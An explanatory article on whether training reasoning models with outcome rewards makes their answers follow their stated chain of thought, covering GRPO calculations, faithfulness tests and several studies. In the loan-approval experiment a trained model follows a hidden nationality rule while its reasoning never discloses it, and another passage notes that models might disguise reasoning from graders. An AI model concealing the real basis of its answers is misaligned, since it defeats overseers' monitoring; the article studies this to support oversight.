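# Training pressure for answers to follow from stated reasoning

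## Stated reasoning, final answers and the reward that trains them

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working before it answers. Asked for 17 × 24, it may write that 17 × 20 is 340, that 17 × 4 is 68 and that the two add up to 408, and then give 408 as its answer. The working is the model's stated reasoning, which most of the literature calls its chain of thought. Developers commonly train such models by rewarding correct final answers, and in the simplest set-up the content of the working does not affect the reward.

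Users can check a model's written reasoning for mistakes, and developers can search it for signs of misbehaviour. Xin (2026) states in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* that monitoring this reasoning helps with safety only if the final answer actually depends on it. Researchers disagree about whether rewarding correct answers produces that dependence. This disagreement is easily confused with several related ones, so it helps to first explain how a model produces its reasoning and its answer.

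### One stream of text

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It uses all the text so far to compute a probability for each possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. It produces both its reasoning and its answer this way. The programmer Armin Ronacher remarked in August 2026 that reasoning traces "really are just text", which a model writes to a scratchpad before its answer. Formatting separates the reasoning from the answer. For example, the prompt template in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, instructs the model to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another.

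Nearly all of these models are transformers, neural networks built from a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets every position in the text draw on the positions before it. When the model writes its answer, it can therefore use both the working and the question. It could add the 340 and 68 in the working, but it could also multiply 17 by 24 from scratch inside its layers, recall the product from its training data, or copy it from a hint in the prompt. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of multi-step reasoning, describes evidence that a model may follow its written steps and solve the problem directly from the question at the same time.

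Nothing in the architecture forces a model's final answer to follow from its stated reasoning. A model whose reasoning ends with 398 can still answer 408. When the reasoning and the answer agree, it must be because of what the model learned.

### What written steps add

The standard explanation for why it is worth writing out the working concerns serial computation, in which each step needs the result of the one before. For example, suppose four boxes hold four letters and someone reads out a long list of swaps. Each swap acts on the arrangement left by the previous one, so there is no obvious way to do them all at once.

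A transformer computes each token in a single pass through a fixed number of layers. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Ceiling of a Task* that a longer input makes this computation wider but not deeper, and that the model can gain depth only by writing a token and feeding it back in as input. Writing T tokens gives the model T passes in sequence, and the tokens carry results from each pass to the next. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) compares each intermediate token to a recurrent state, a memory that a network updates as it goes.

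Theorists have made this precise by comparing transformers with circuits of logic gates. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, consider a transformer with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision. If it answers directly, it can compute only functions in AC⁰, a class of functions computed by constant-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates. If it writes T steps first, it can compute anything that a circuit of T gates can. But if the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, it is still limited to functions in AC⁰.

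*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys results under a more generous assumption, that numerical precision grows slowly with the input. Transformers that answer directly can then solve only problems in TC⁰, a class whose circuits can also use majority-vote gates. With polynomially many written steps and one idealised form of attention, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Kolaitis and Sengupta call transformers with written steps strictly more powerful than those without, but how much more powerful is partly conjecture, since nobody has proved that TC⁰ is smaller than polynomial time.

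Those theorems concern what some transformer could do, whereas He and colleagues ask what a particular trained transformer can do. They argue that because the model produces its answer in one pass over the question and the finished reasoning, it cannot make up for serial work that the reasoning left undone. If an experimenter replaces the reasoning with something that does not depend on its content, such as a row of filler tokens, accuracy must fall to the best that any constant-depth circuit can achieve on the task, however the model was trained, and on some tasks that is no better than guessing.

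He and colleagues state explicitly that the theorem does not require the reasoning to be faithful or readable by humans. The tokens have to carry the intermediate results, but might do so in a form no reader would recognise. The theorem also has little bearing on a problem like 17 × 24, which a large model may well solve in a single pass. Whether a model needs to write out its working depends on the model as well as the question.

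### Outcome reward and GRPO

An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct. When a program can check the answer, the training is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *DeepSeek-R1* describes a simple example, DeepSeek-R1-Zero. A program compared the model's answers to mathematics problems with the known answers and ran its code for programming problems against test cases. A second reward, with equal weight, went to responses that put the reasoning inside the proper tags. The developers placed no constraint on what the reasoning contained because they suspected that human-defined patterns would limit what the model could discover.

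They used an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) had introduced. For each question the model writes a group of responses, 16 of them in the case of DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The program scores each response, say 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The algorithm then turns each score r into an advantage:

advantage = (r − average score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

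Suppose 4 of the 16 responses are correct. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct response has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable. Other terms in the formula limit the size of each update and keep the model close to a reference version of itself. If all 16 responses get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

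Under an outcome reward, GRPO gives the same advantage to every token in the response. The multiplication, any digressions or slips, and the final answer all receive +1.73. *VeriGate* (2026), a paper on supervising individual steps, observes that GRPO has no explicit mechanism for crediting one step rather than another. In the version of GRPO that *DeepSeekMath* calls process supervision, a second model scores each step of the reasoning, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores for the steps that follow.

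An outcome reward alone scores only the final answer. If the correct answer is 408, a response that gives 408 earns full marks even when its working ends on 398, while a response whose working reaches 408 but which answers 398 earns nothing. If training still favours answers that match the working, it must be because such answers are correct more often over many questions.

### Need, reliance, support and disclosure

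Discussions of whether stated reasoning is "faithful" tend to conflate four properties. A model *needs* its reasoning on a task if it is much less accurate when it must answer without writing any reasoning first. It *relies* on the reasoning if changing or removing the text changes the answer. The reasoning *supports* the answer if a reader given the text would reach the same answer. *Disclosure* holds if the text mentions the influences that affected the answer.

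If a response adds 340 and 68 to get 408 and then answers 408, the transcript shows only that the stated reasoning supports the answer. It does not show whether the model could have answered 408 without the working, or what it would have answered if the working had contained an error.

If the working slips at the addition and ends on 398, but the final answer is still 408, the working no longer supports the answer, because a reader following it would say 398. The model may still have relied on part of the working, by taking 340 and 68 from it and adding them again correctly, so the contradiction doesn't show that the model ignored its reasoning.

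A model might also settle on 408 from the question alone and then write out a correct multiplication. This response would be identical to one that reached 408 by doing the multiplication. The working fully supports the answer, but the answer doesn't rely on it, since different working would have left the answer unchanged. Something similar can happen partway through a long response. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) look for this by measuring the model's answer probabilities at the end of each reasoning step. Once the answer has settled, later steps don't change its probability, and the paper calls these steps epiphenomenal.

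Finally, suppose the prompt includes a note giving the answer as 408. The model takes the number from the note and writes out a multiplication that never mentions the note. The working supports the answer but doesn't disclose where it came from. Xin, discussing earlier research on hints, distinguishes whether a text discloses an influence from whether the answer depends on the written steps.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, formally distinguish reliance from support. Reliance is absent if, for a fixed question, the reasoning makes no difference to the answer. Their counterpart to support, which they call sufficiency, is present if, for fixed reasoning, the question makes no further difference to the answer. Neither property implies the other, since a model can write detailed, checkable reasoning that has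 no causal effect on its answer, or give an answer that depends on reasoning too vague for anyone else to follow.

### How researchers test for them

The simplest test is for whether a model needs its stated reasoning to answer correctly. An experimenter makes the model answer at once, for example by starting its response at the point where the answer belongs, and compares its accuracy with and without the reasoning. This comparison can exaggerate the need, because a model that has always written its reasoning first may do worse on direct answers because answering that way is unfamiliar. *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, a forum post about what reinforcement learning leaves behind in stated reasoning, offers this explanation for one such drop in accuracy.

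A second approach is to cut the reasoning short and force an answer. Yu and colleagues do this after each token, measure how far the probability of the model's eventual answer differs from its probability given the full text, and average the differences. A score near zero means that the answer was set from the start. A high score is harder to interpret, because the method can end up locating the sentence where the answer first appears. On mathematics benchmarks, He and colleagues found that accuracy after a cut depends on how often the text that is kept already states the answer.

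Inserting an error tests whether the answer follows particular steps. If 68 is changed to 58 in the working, a model that follows its text should answer 398. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, alter one step, delete everything after it and make the model continue from there. They classify the result as silent bypass if the model carries on with the correct reasoning as though the error were absent, self-correction if it points out the error and recovers, and error propagation if it follows the wrong step to a wrong answer. Showing the model the altered reasoning and asking for the answer in a new turn would be simpler, but the model could then start over from the question.

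Of the three, error propagation is the most reliable measurement. Jia and Mu used another AI model to label the continuations, and among those without error propagation, the share labelled as bypass ranged from 4.0% to 89.2% depending on the labelling instructions. They also distinguish forced early answers, which test whether the model needs its reasoning, from inserted errors, which test whether wrong reasoning constrains what comes next. A model might need its reasoning and still notice that 17 × 4 is not 58, so a low rate of error propagation does not prove that the model didn't use the reasoning.

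Xin's version of the test uses the boxes and swaps described earlier. A program tracks the correct arrangement after every swap, so it can replace one arrangement with a wrong but possible one and compute which answer would follow. This separates answers that follow the edit from answers that are wrong for some other reason. Xin also reports results for only the problems where the model's own steps were correct up to the edit. A model that cannot track the boxes will also fail to follow an edit, whether or not it relies on its stated reasoning.

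Researchers test support by giving the reasoning to another model. Yu and colleagues delete the original model's answer from the text and give what remains to a second language model, once with the question and once without. If the two replies agree, the reasoning counts as sufficient. Yu and colleagues describe the measure as permissive because a text can pass without containing every necessary step. The measure also compares the second model's replies only with each other, so working that ends on 398 could pass even though the original model answered 408. Establishing support, as defined above, also requires comparing the second model's reply with the original model's answer.

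A different experiment tests whether the reasoning discloses what influenced the answer. Researchers put a hint in the prompt, confirm that it changes the answer, and check whether the reasoning mentions it.

### Computation and rationalisation

*Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (Li, Damianou and colleagues, 2025) draws a distinction that underlies these tests, between chain of thought as computation and chain of thought as rationalisation. In computation, the model uses the text to reach its answer, whereas in rationalisation it has already determined the answer by other means and the text is a plausible justification after the fact. If altering the reasoning spoils the answer, pure rationalisation becomes less likely. But Li and colleagues caution that the model may still draw on more than the text, including processes it never puts into words.

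In the essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist says that much of the experimental literature on CoT faithfulness tests whether the final answer is a function of the written reasoning alone. Readers want to know whether the written reasoning reflects the model's actual thinking. The essay argues that the first property is neither necessary nor sufficient for the second.

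An explanation can be accurate even if the answer doesn't depend on it, because the two may have a common cause. If a question is easy, the model may work out the result in a single pass, then write both the explanation and the answer from it. Dependence also doesn't guarantee that the explanation is accurate, because the answer can depend on the text in a way other than the apparent one. For example, a model might write what looks like an argument from B to A, while the wording carries a hidden argument from C to A. The answer would then depend entirely on the text, but a reader would still be misled about why the model gave it.

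The essay also questions whether an answer should always depend on the text before it. Suppose a machine takes over your voice and makes you say, "Paris is in France. Everyone in France speaks Italian. The language most commonly spoken in Paris is". The machine then switches off, and you have to finish the sentence. The true answer, "French", contradicts what you were made to say, so an experiment that inserts errors into the reasoning would count it as unfaithful.

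These are good objections to reading the tests the same way in every case, but they lose some force as tasks get harder. The common-cause explanation and the Paris example both assume that the model can reach the answer without the text. When it can't, the text cannot be a transcript of reasoning the model had already finished. The text could still carry a hidden argument, because a model can do serial computation through tokens without using their ordinary meaning. So a model that succeeds on a task it can't do without the text must rely on the text in some way, but its answer may or may not follow from what the text means.

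According to the claim at issue, training closes that gap. When a model cannot solve a task reliably without accurate written steps, training it on outcome reward makes it more likely to give the answer those steps lead to. There are two competing accounts. One is the vestigial account, named after *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, in which training reinforces whatever reasoning has accompanied reward, whether or not the model used it. In the other, which could be called the token-computation account, written tokens can improve answers without their meaning supporting those answers. This account draws on two lines of work that Pan and colleagues review: experiments in which models benefit from meaningless filler tokens, and the argument by Barez and colleagues, in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, that a written rationale captures at most part of a computation spread across many parallel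 paths.

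## The view that needing the reasoning makes answers follow from it

Safety researchers have made this claim informally in online discussions. In one discussion about whether it is safer to reward a model for correct answers or for reasoning in approved ways, a participant argued that outcome reward makes models more faithful, since a model scores better if it draws on "earlier tokens to get the right answer". The participant argued that rewarding a certain kind of reasoning has the opposite effect, because the model earns that reward whatever the outcome.

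The same participant expected outcome reward to make reasoning less legible, since a model may discover strategies that people don't know it is using. The prediction that answers will rely on the reasoning therefore doesn't imply that a reader could follow the text to the same answer, or that the text would disclose everything that influenced the answer.

A more cautious version of this view came out of a debate about *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes. Part of its case for monitoring is that a model has to write out its reasoning on hard enough tasks. A critic objected that training puts essentially no pressure on the reasoning to represent the model's actual thought process, "just for it to be useful for the final answer". Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who co-wrote the paper,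 replied that there is essentially no pressure for good grammar either, and asked whether the critic was surprised that models' reasoning usually has it. Shah thought the a priori case for reasoning being monitorable on hard tasks was substantially better than the case for good grammar. Shah had first written "faithful" instead of "monitorable", but changed it because it was unclear what people meant by "faithful".

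Another participant doubted the point about grammar, citing a garbled passage of reasoning from an OpenAI model, but agreed that there is "a strong a priori case" on hard tasks. This participant took the claim to mean that the reasoning at least makes clear that the AI is doing the task, which is much weaker than saying that the reasoning supports the answer. For example, if a model's working for 17 times 24 ends on 398 but the model then answers 408, the working still makes clear that the model is doing the multiplication, but it doesn't support the answer.

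The critic also concedes most of what the argument needs. If training pushes the reasoning to be useful for the final answer, the model has to use that reasoning, at least when it cannot get the answer another way. On legibility, Shah wrote in a later exchange that he had not seen evidence that typical amounts of outcome training make reasoning illegible by default. He added that even fully illegible reasoning in OpenAI's models would not convince him unless other developers' models showed it too.

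### The reward for following the reasoning

A small calculation, offered only as an illustration, shows how strong this pressure might be. Suppose a model has finished its reasoning and must now answer. It can give the answer the reasoning leads to, which is correct with probability q. Or it can disregard the reasoning and answer from the question alone, which gives a correct answer with probability b. If it follows the reasoning a fraction f of the time, then

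accuracy = fq + (1 − f)b

Going from never following the reasoning to always following it changes accuracy by q − b, so outcome reward favours following it when q is larger than b and ignoring it when b is larger.

The reward is the same for either route when both give the right answer or both give a wrong one. So q − b is also the probability that only the reasoning is right minus the probability that only the direct answer is right. The table gives three cases and assumes, for simplicity, that the two routes go wrong independently.

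| Reasoning right (q) | Direct answer right (b) | Only reasoning right | Only direct answer right | q − b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.02 | +0.70 |
| 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.057 | 0.047 | +0.01 |
| 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.35 | −0.20 |

With q = 0.8 and b = 0.1, the model needs its reasoning, and following it raises accuracy from 10% to 80%. With q = 0.95 and b = 0.94, the reasoning is better than in the first case, but following it raises accuracy by only one percentage point because the model hardly needs it. With q = 0.5 and b = 0.7, following the reasoning lowers accuracy by 20 percentage points, so outcome reward would teach the model to ignore it.

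The same quantities give the advantages under GRPO. Suppose the model currently follows its reasoning half the time. In the first case, responses that follow the reasoning have an expected advantage of about +0.70, and the others about −0.70. In the second case, the expected advantages are about +0.02 and −0.02. In the third, responses that follow the reasoning average −0.20. If the model never follows its reasoning, no response in the group does, so the reward cannot reinforce following it.

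These figures assume that a model either always follows its reasoning or never does. A model that could tell good reasoning from bad would do better by following only the good. In the first case, perfect judgement would add only 2 points to the accuracy of a model that always follows. In the second, it would add 4.7 points, while the difference between always following and never following is only 1 point. So on questions a model can answer directly, the larger reward may be for learning to check the reasoning, and a model that checks will sometimes give an answer that contradicts its stated reasoning.

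Training also changes q and b. Better reasoning raises accuracy only in proportion to f, since it doesn't help when the model ignores it. As q rises, following the reasoning improves accuracy more, so good reasoning and the habit of following it can reinforce each other. But a model that seldom follows its reasoning gains mostly from improving its direct answers, which raises b and reduces the benefit of following. Two models that start with the same q and b but different f could therefore end up with different habits.

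The theorems on serial computation imply that, on some tasks, there is a limit to how far training can raise b. On those tasks, the gap between q and b can close only if the reasoning gets worse. There is no such limit on a task like 17 × 24. Researchers at Anthropic have tested whether a habit learned on the first kind of task carries over to the second.

The calculation gives the model only two options. It leaves out a third, from the token-computation account, in which the written tokens help but their meaning doesn't support the answer. A large q − b is a reason to expect the model to use the reasoning instead of ignoring it, but it doesn't rule out the third option.

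### A theorem about correct reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, prove a related result. Where the calculation above sorted responses by whether the answer follows the reasoning, they sort them by whether the reasoning is correct. They count reasoning as correct if it expresses "necessary and accurate logics that lead to the ground truth". For a given question, three probabilities matter:

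- p is the probability that the model writes correct reasoning.
- α is the probability that the answer is right after correct reasoning.
- β is the probability that the answer is right after incorrect reasoning.

The main assumption, which Wen and colleagues call the Logic Prior, is that α is greater than β. They base it on the belief that pretraining has already given the model a good deal of knowledge and logic. They also assume that the group of responses is large and that the responses don't all get the same score.

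The proof takes a few lines. With scores of 1 and 0, the average score is

μ = pα + (1 − p)β

Responses with correct reasoning score α on average, so their expected advantage is (α − μ)/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the scores. For responses with incorrect reasoning it is (β − μ)/σ. Substituting the expression for μ gives

correct reasoning: (1 − p)(α − β)/σ

incorrect reasoning: −p(α − β)/σ

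Because α is greater than β, the first is positive and the second is negative. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely, so on average correct reasoning becomes more common. Wen and colleagues conclude that p rises with every update.

Suppose the model reasons correctly 30% of the time (p = 0.3), and correct reasoning leads to a right answer 90% of the time (α = 0.9). If incorrect reasoning leads to a right answer 10% of the time (β = 0.1), the average score is 0.34. Since every score is 0 or 1, the standard deviation is √(μ(1 − μ)), or about 0.47. The expected advantage is then about +1.18 for correct reasoning and −0.51 for incorrect reasoning.

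Now suppose the answer is easy to get without sound reasoning, so that β = 0.85. The average score rises to 0.865 and the standard deviation falls to about 0.34. The expected advantages shrink to about +0.10 and −0.04. Their signs still agree with the theorem, but the pressure towards correct reasoning is less than a tenth of what it was.

These are averages over many responses. In the example with β = 0.1, every right answer has an advantage of about +1.39, even after a mistake in the reasoning, and every wrong answer has an advantage of about −0.72, even after correct reasoning. Correct reasoning has a higher average advantage because right answers follow it more often.

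### What the theorem assumes

The formula is the same as the one for the answer step, with the responses sorted differently. Replacing p with f, α with q and β with b gives the expected advantages for following and ignoring the reasoning. GRPO gives a positive expected advantage to any kind of response that is right more often than the rest. In the 2025 version of the paper, Wen and colleagues (2025) replace "correct versus incorrect" with "long versus short" and offer the result as an explanation of why DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses grew longer during training. The assumption that α exceeds β is therefore the only part of the theorem specific to reasoning.

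That assumption already implies that the model relies on its reasoning in some way. For a fixed question and fixed weights, the model's responses differ only because it samples different tokens, and the reasoning can affect the answer only through those tokens. If the model ignored its reasoning when it answered, it would be right equally often after good and bad reasoning, and α would equal β. If α and β differ, the answer varies with the text of the reasoning.

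The theorem shows that outcome reward favours correct reasoning in a model whose answers already depend to some extent on its reasoning. It doesn't show that outcome reward creates or strengthens that dependence. Wen and colleagues suggest that the dependence will grow during training, with α rising and β falling, so that the gap widens and the process speeds up. They don't prove this, because the proof treats α and β as given. Deriving the dependence itself would require analysing how training changes a particular network, which a later proof about graph traversal attempts.

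The rest of the result concerns only the questions the model is training on, and Wen and colleagues say it gives no guarantee about new ones. They also acknowledge that the assumption can fail, because a pretrained model may have biases or false beliefs that happen to produce right answers. If β is greater than α, the signs reverse and training reinforces the bad reasoning. They suspect this reinforcement explains why DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, but they don't test this.

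### Counting only answers with correct reasoning

Wen and colleagues' experiments address a dispute about what outcome training adds to a model. Researchers often measure a model by Pass@K, the probability that at least one of K sampled answers is correct. Earlier research had found that a trained model does better than the original with one attempt, but the original catches up and may overtake it when both have many attempts. Some researchers concluded that the original model already contained all the correct lines of reasoning, and training only made it produce them more often.

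Wen and colleagues reply that a model given many attempts can reach a right answer through bad reasoning. Their example is from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition whose answers are whole numbers. The question is about rhombuses whose corners lie on a hyperbola and whose diagonals cross at the origin. The original model's solution includes the false claim that the rhombus must be a square, then puts the crossing point somewhere other than the origin, but its final answer of 480 is correct.

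The alternative measure, CoT-Pass@K, requires at least one of the K responses to have both a correct answer and correct reasoning. Suppose 4 of 16 responses have the right answer, but only one of those four also has correct reasoning. If four of the 16 are drawn at random, the chance of getting at least one right answer is about 73%, while the chance of getting the one that also has correct reasoning is 25%.

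Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B, an open model that had not been through this kind of training, with DAPO-Qwen-32B, which other developers had made from it by training on about 17,000 mathematics problems with a GRPO-style method. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, checked the reasoning in each response three times. They report results under three standards, which require at least one, most, or all of the checks to pass.

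On the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, the original model caught up with the trained model on Pass@K as the number of attempts grew, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-Pass@K at every K up to 1,024. The gap was widest on the 2025 problems, which came out after the original model's training data ended, so it could not have memorised the solutions.

The improvement also began early. Wen and colleagues repeated the training and saw notable gains on AIME 2024 within the first 20 steps of 16 model updates each. On the training questions, the share of right answers that came with correct reasoning rose from the start. Their run reached about 44% accuracy on a single attempt, below the 50% or more that the method's developers had reported.

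Another experiment gives some evidence that doesn't depend on the judge. Wen and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train fresh copies of the original model on reasoning from successive stages of training. Reasoning from later stages produced better models, and a copy trained on the final model's reasoning nearly matched that model's accuracy. This held even for reasoning that the judge had marked as incorrect, which suggests that the text improved in ways a verdict of correct or incorrect doesn't capture.

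The trained model's lead was less pronounced on two easier sets of mathematics problems, and the model showed no improvement on a set with many physics questions. Outcome training also produced no clear gap at large K for a smaller mathematics model that had already learned from a stronger model's reasoning. Wen and colleagues suspect that this smaller model had little left to learn from a reward for correct answers.

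The judge is the weakest part of the evidence. Requiring all three checks to pass would filter out most mistakes if the checks were independent, but one model made all three and may miss the same kind of error every time. Wen and colleagues inspected some difficult cases by hand and found the judge reliable on them. They also acknowledge that the model may instead have learned to write reasoning in which this particular judge can't find an error.

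The figures from the end of training fit the theorem less well than the early ones. After 400 steps the model answered most of the fully optimised training questions correctly almost every time, but in the median case the judge accepted the reasoning behind only about 70% of those right answers. Responses with flawed reasoning must therefore also have reached the right answer nearly every time. This puts β close to 1 on those questions, although Wen and colleagues expected it to fall. Some of the flaws may be small slips or false alarms by the judge. But when every answer in a group is right, every response gets an advantage of zero, so training puts no further pressure on the reasoning. Wen and colleagues point out that a reward based on answers alone may then be unable to remove the remaining errors.

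CoT-Pass@K also doesn't measure how much the answer depends on the reasoning. It counts a response if the reasoning and the answer are both correct, even if the model would have given the same answer after different reasoning. These experiments are fairly good evidence that outcome training can make reasoning correct more often on hard problems, as the theorem predicts. Testing whether training made the answers depend more on the reasoning would require altering the reasoning of both the untrained and trained models and comparing the effects on their answers.

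### When the pressure should be strong

The calculations imply that outcome reward will push answers to follow the reasoning only if the reasoning is more accurate than the alternative. This is a problem at the start of training on hard tasks. If the reasoning is right 5% of the time and a direct answer 1% of the time, the model badly needs its reasoning, but following it raises accuracy by only four percentage points. If the reasoning is never right, following it gains nothing.

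The answers the model gives without reasoning also have to be poor. Whether they are depends on the model as well as the task, so following the steps of 17 × 24 could greatly increase a small model's reward but barely change that of its larger successor.

The answer must also be hard to guess. A model that knows nothing about a true-or-false question can still be right half the time. With p = 0.3 and α = 0.9 as before, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts the expected advantage of correct reasoning from 1.18 to about 0.58. Programming tasks are harder to guess because the model's code has to run and pass tests, and Wen and colleagues accept plain Pass@K as a reliable measure there. On most versions of one programming benchmark, a model with outcome training beat its predecessor even when both had many attempts.

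Finally, the reward must not score the text of the reasoning. Suppose a grader penalizes certain reasoning, and the model can avoid the penalty by writing harmless text that doesn't help with the answer. The model gains by doing so whenever the penalty is larger than q − b. With q = 0.8 and b = 0.1, the penalty must exceed 0.7, but with q = 0.95 and b = 0.94, a penalty of 0.02 is enough. A model that needs its reasoning therefore loses more reward by replacing it with harmless text, although it might learn to keep the useful content and disguise it.

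Developers don't always meet this last condition. According to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, OpenAI accidentally let the language models that scored responses see the chains of thought during some of the reinforcement learning for recent models. Anthropic has also graded chains of thought by accident. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences, which included evidence that the grading had not damaged monitorability.

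Korbak and colleagues point out that the same weights generally produce both the reasoning and the final output, so training a model to make its outputs look good may also change how it reasons, even if the grader sees only the outputs.

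## The view that training keeps whatever reasoning accompanies reward

Outcome training reinforces everything in a successful response, including text that did nothing to produce the answer. In the April 2025 post *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, Caleb Biddulph argues that much of a trained model's stated reasoning is left over from this process. Biddulph had previously expected training to strip reasoning down until every token was useful. The post instead compares reinforcement learning to evolution, which keeps whatever happened to work and can leave vestigial organs.

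*Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) illustrates credit assignment (working out which actions led to success) with an athlete who wins some important games in red socks and then wears them to every important game. Similarly, if a model happens to repeat a word after good reasoning and the response succeeds, training reinforces both the reasoning and the repetition.

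In the earlier group of 16 responses, each of the 4 right answers has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If a stock phrase appears in three right responses and three wrong ones, those six responses have an average advantage of about +0.58, so training will tend to make the phrase more common. This happens whether the phrase helped the model or merely tends to follow reasoning that did.

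But if the phrase merely follows useful reasoning, it becomes more common because that reasoning does. Writing something else at that point would have earned the same reward, so on average training doesn't favour the phrase. A useless habit can still spread by luck, because training uses a limited number of samples. Meta's report on its code model CWM, quoted by a commenter on 1a3orn's post, describes a possible example, in which gibberish usually lowers the reward and becomes rarer early in training but can increase later when some successful responses contain it.

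Biddulph's case is stronger for text that was once useful. A model may begin by working out the answer in writing and later learn to get it directly. The text no longer helps, but rewarding correct answers does not train the model to drop it. The penalty in GRPO for moving too far from a reference model may help preserve it. Another commenter on 1a3orn's post describes a program trained with a similar algorithm to land a simulated spacecraft. According to the commenter, it keeps firing its rockets at random after landing because this keeps it close to its original random behaviour.

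### The loan-approval experiment

Biddulph's main example comes from *Do models say what they learn?* (2025), by Andy Arditi and colleagues. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model with 7 billion parameters, descriptions of invented people applying for a $5,000 loan. Each gave the applicant's age, gender, education, occupation, nationality, income and expenses. They told the model to act as a loan officer, assess whether the applicant was likely to repay, write out its analysis and then recommend approval or rejection.

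In the main experiment, the correct answer depended only on nationality. The model had to approve every Canadian and reject every American. The prompt didn't mention this rule, so the model could discover it only through the reward.

Arditi and colleagues trained the model with GRPO and three rewards:

- up to 0.5 for putting the reasoning and the recommendation inside the proper tags
- up to 0.5 for recommending either "approve" or "reject"
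- up to 2 for the correct recommendation.

None of these scored the content of the reasoning. But the first gave the model some incentive to keep writing reasoning, so the fact that it still did so at the end of training is weak evidence that models keep writing useless text without any reward for it.

The model learned the rule within about 150 training steps, and its recommendations then followed it for about 99.5% of 2,000 new applicants. Nationality appeared in the reasoning of 43.9% of responses, compared with 42.8% before training. It usually appeared in a recap of the application and was never given as a factor in the decision.

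Training changed the reasoning, but the change is visible only when responses are compared side by side. Arditi and colleagues show two applications that differ only in nationality, each from a 65-year-old man whose expenses exceed his income by $1,090. The model called the Canadian's deficit a minor concern and recommended approval. It recommended rejecting the American's application, warning of financial strain and approaching retirement. Each response gives reasons that support its recommendation, but neither discloses the role of nationality.

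The result somewhat surprised Arditi and colleagues, since nothing in the training pushed the model to make its reasoning look respectable. They caution that they tested only one model, and that its earlier training as a chat model may have discouraged it from citing nationality in a loan decision. They also point out that training can hardly reinforce an explanation the model never gives.

### Which attributes the reasoning came to mention

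Arditi and colleagues repeated the experiment with rules based on gender, age, education, occupation and net income (income minus expenses). The model learned all of them except a rule to approve only applicants whose highest qualification was a high school degree. Another language model, GPT-4o mini, judged whether each response mentioned the relevant attribute and whether it used the attribute to justify the recommendation.

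Mentions of gender changed the most, rising from about 75% of responses to about 98%. The share of responses that used the attribute as a justification changed only slightly, rising under some rules and falling under others. To explain the direction, Arditi and colleagues took the model from before training and calculated, for each rule, the correlation between using the attribute in the reasoning and giving the correct answer. Training tended to make the model use the attribute more often where the correlation was positive and less often where it was negative.

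Biddulph illustrates this with two opposite rules about net income. When the untrained model discusses net income, it usually treats a surplus as a reason to approve. Training reinforces this reasoning if the rule is to approve applicants with a surplus, because it leads to correct answers. If the rule is to approve applicants with a deficit, the same reasoning leads to wrong answers. The model then does better when it ignores net income, or plays it down and dwells on something like a master's degree, so training reinforces those responses.

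This is good evidence that the text that training reinforces depends on what the model was already inclined to write. It is weaker evidence that the reinforced text is useless. A model that writes "the applicant has a surplus, so approve" will probably approve, in which case the reasoning helped cause the answer. The correlations alone don't show whether the text led to the right answer or merely accompanied it.

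The measurements are also rough, and Arditi and colleagues call this part of the work more preliminary. Under the rule favouring deficits, the trained model tended to describe a surplus as too small to support more debt and a deficit as too small to matter. The judge counted such responses as using net income because it assessed each one separately and could not detect the changing standard. Arditi and colleagues think their method probably overstates how faithful the reasoning was.

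### Answering without the reasoning

Biddulph predicted that the trained loan model would give similar answers without its reasoning, and Arditi tested this by forcing each response to start at the recommendation. He ran the test once with the original prompt, which asks for an analysis, and once with a version that asks only for a recommendation.

| Condition | Recommendations that followed the rule |
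|---|---|
| With reasoning | 99.5% |
| Without reasoning, original prompt | 73.6% |
| Without reasoning, modified prompt | 81.3% |

Biddulph concluded that the reasoning was vestigial, since the model could do most of the computation internally, and attributed the drop in accuracy to the unfamiliar situation. Modifying the prompt to match what the model had to do recovered nearly 8 percentage points of accuracy, which gives the second claim some support.

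The remaining drop is still large. Canadians and Americans were equally common among the applicants, so guessing would be right half the time. Without its reasoning, the model kept only about half to two-thirds of its advantage over guessing, and its error rate rose from 1 in 200 to roughly 1 in 5 or 1 in 4. Some of the drop may come from unfamiliarity with answering directly, and some from losing information that the reasoning text had carried. Training the model briefly on direct answers would help to separate these causes, since a model that had already learned the rule internally should recover almost at once.

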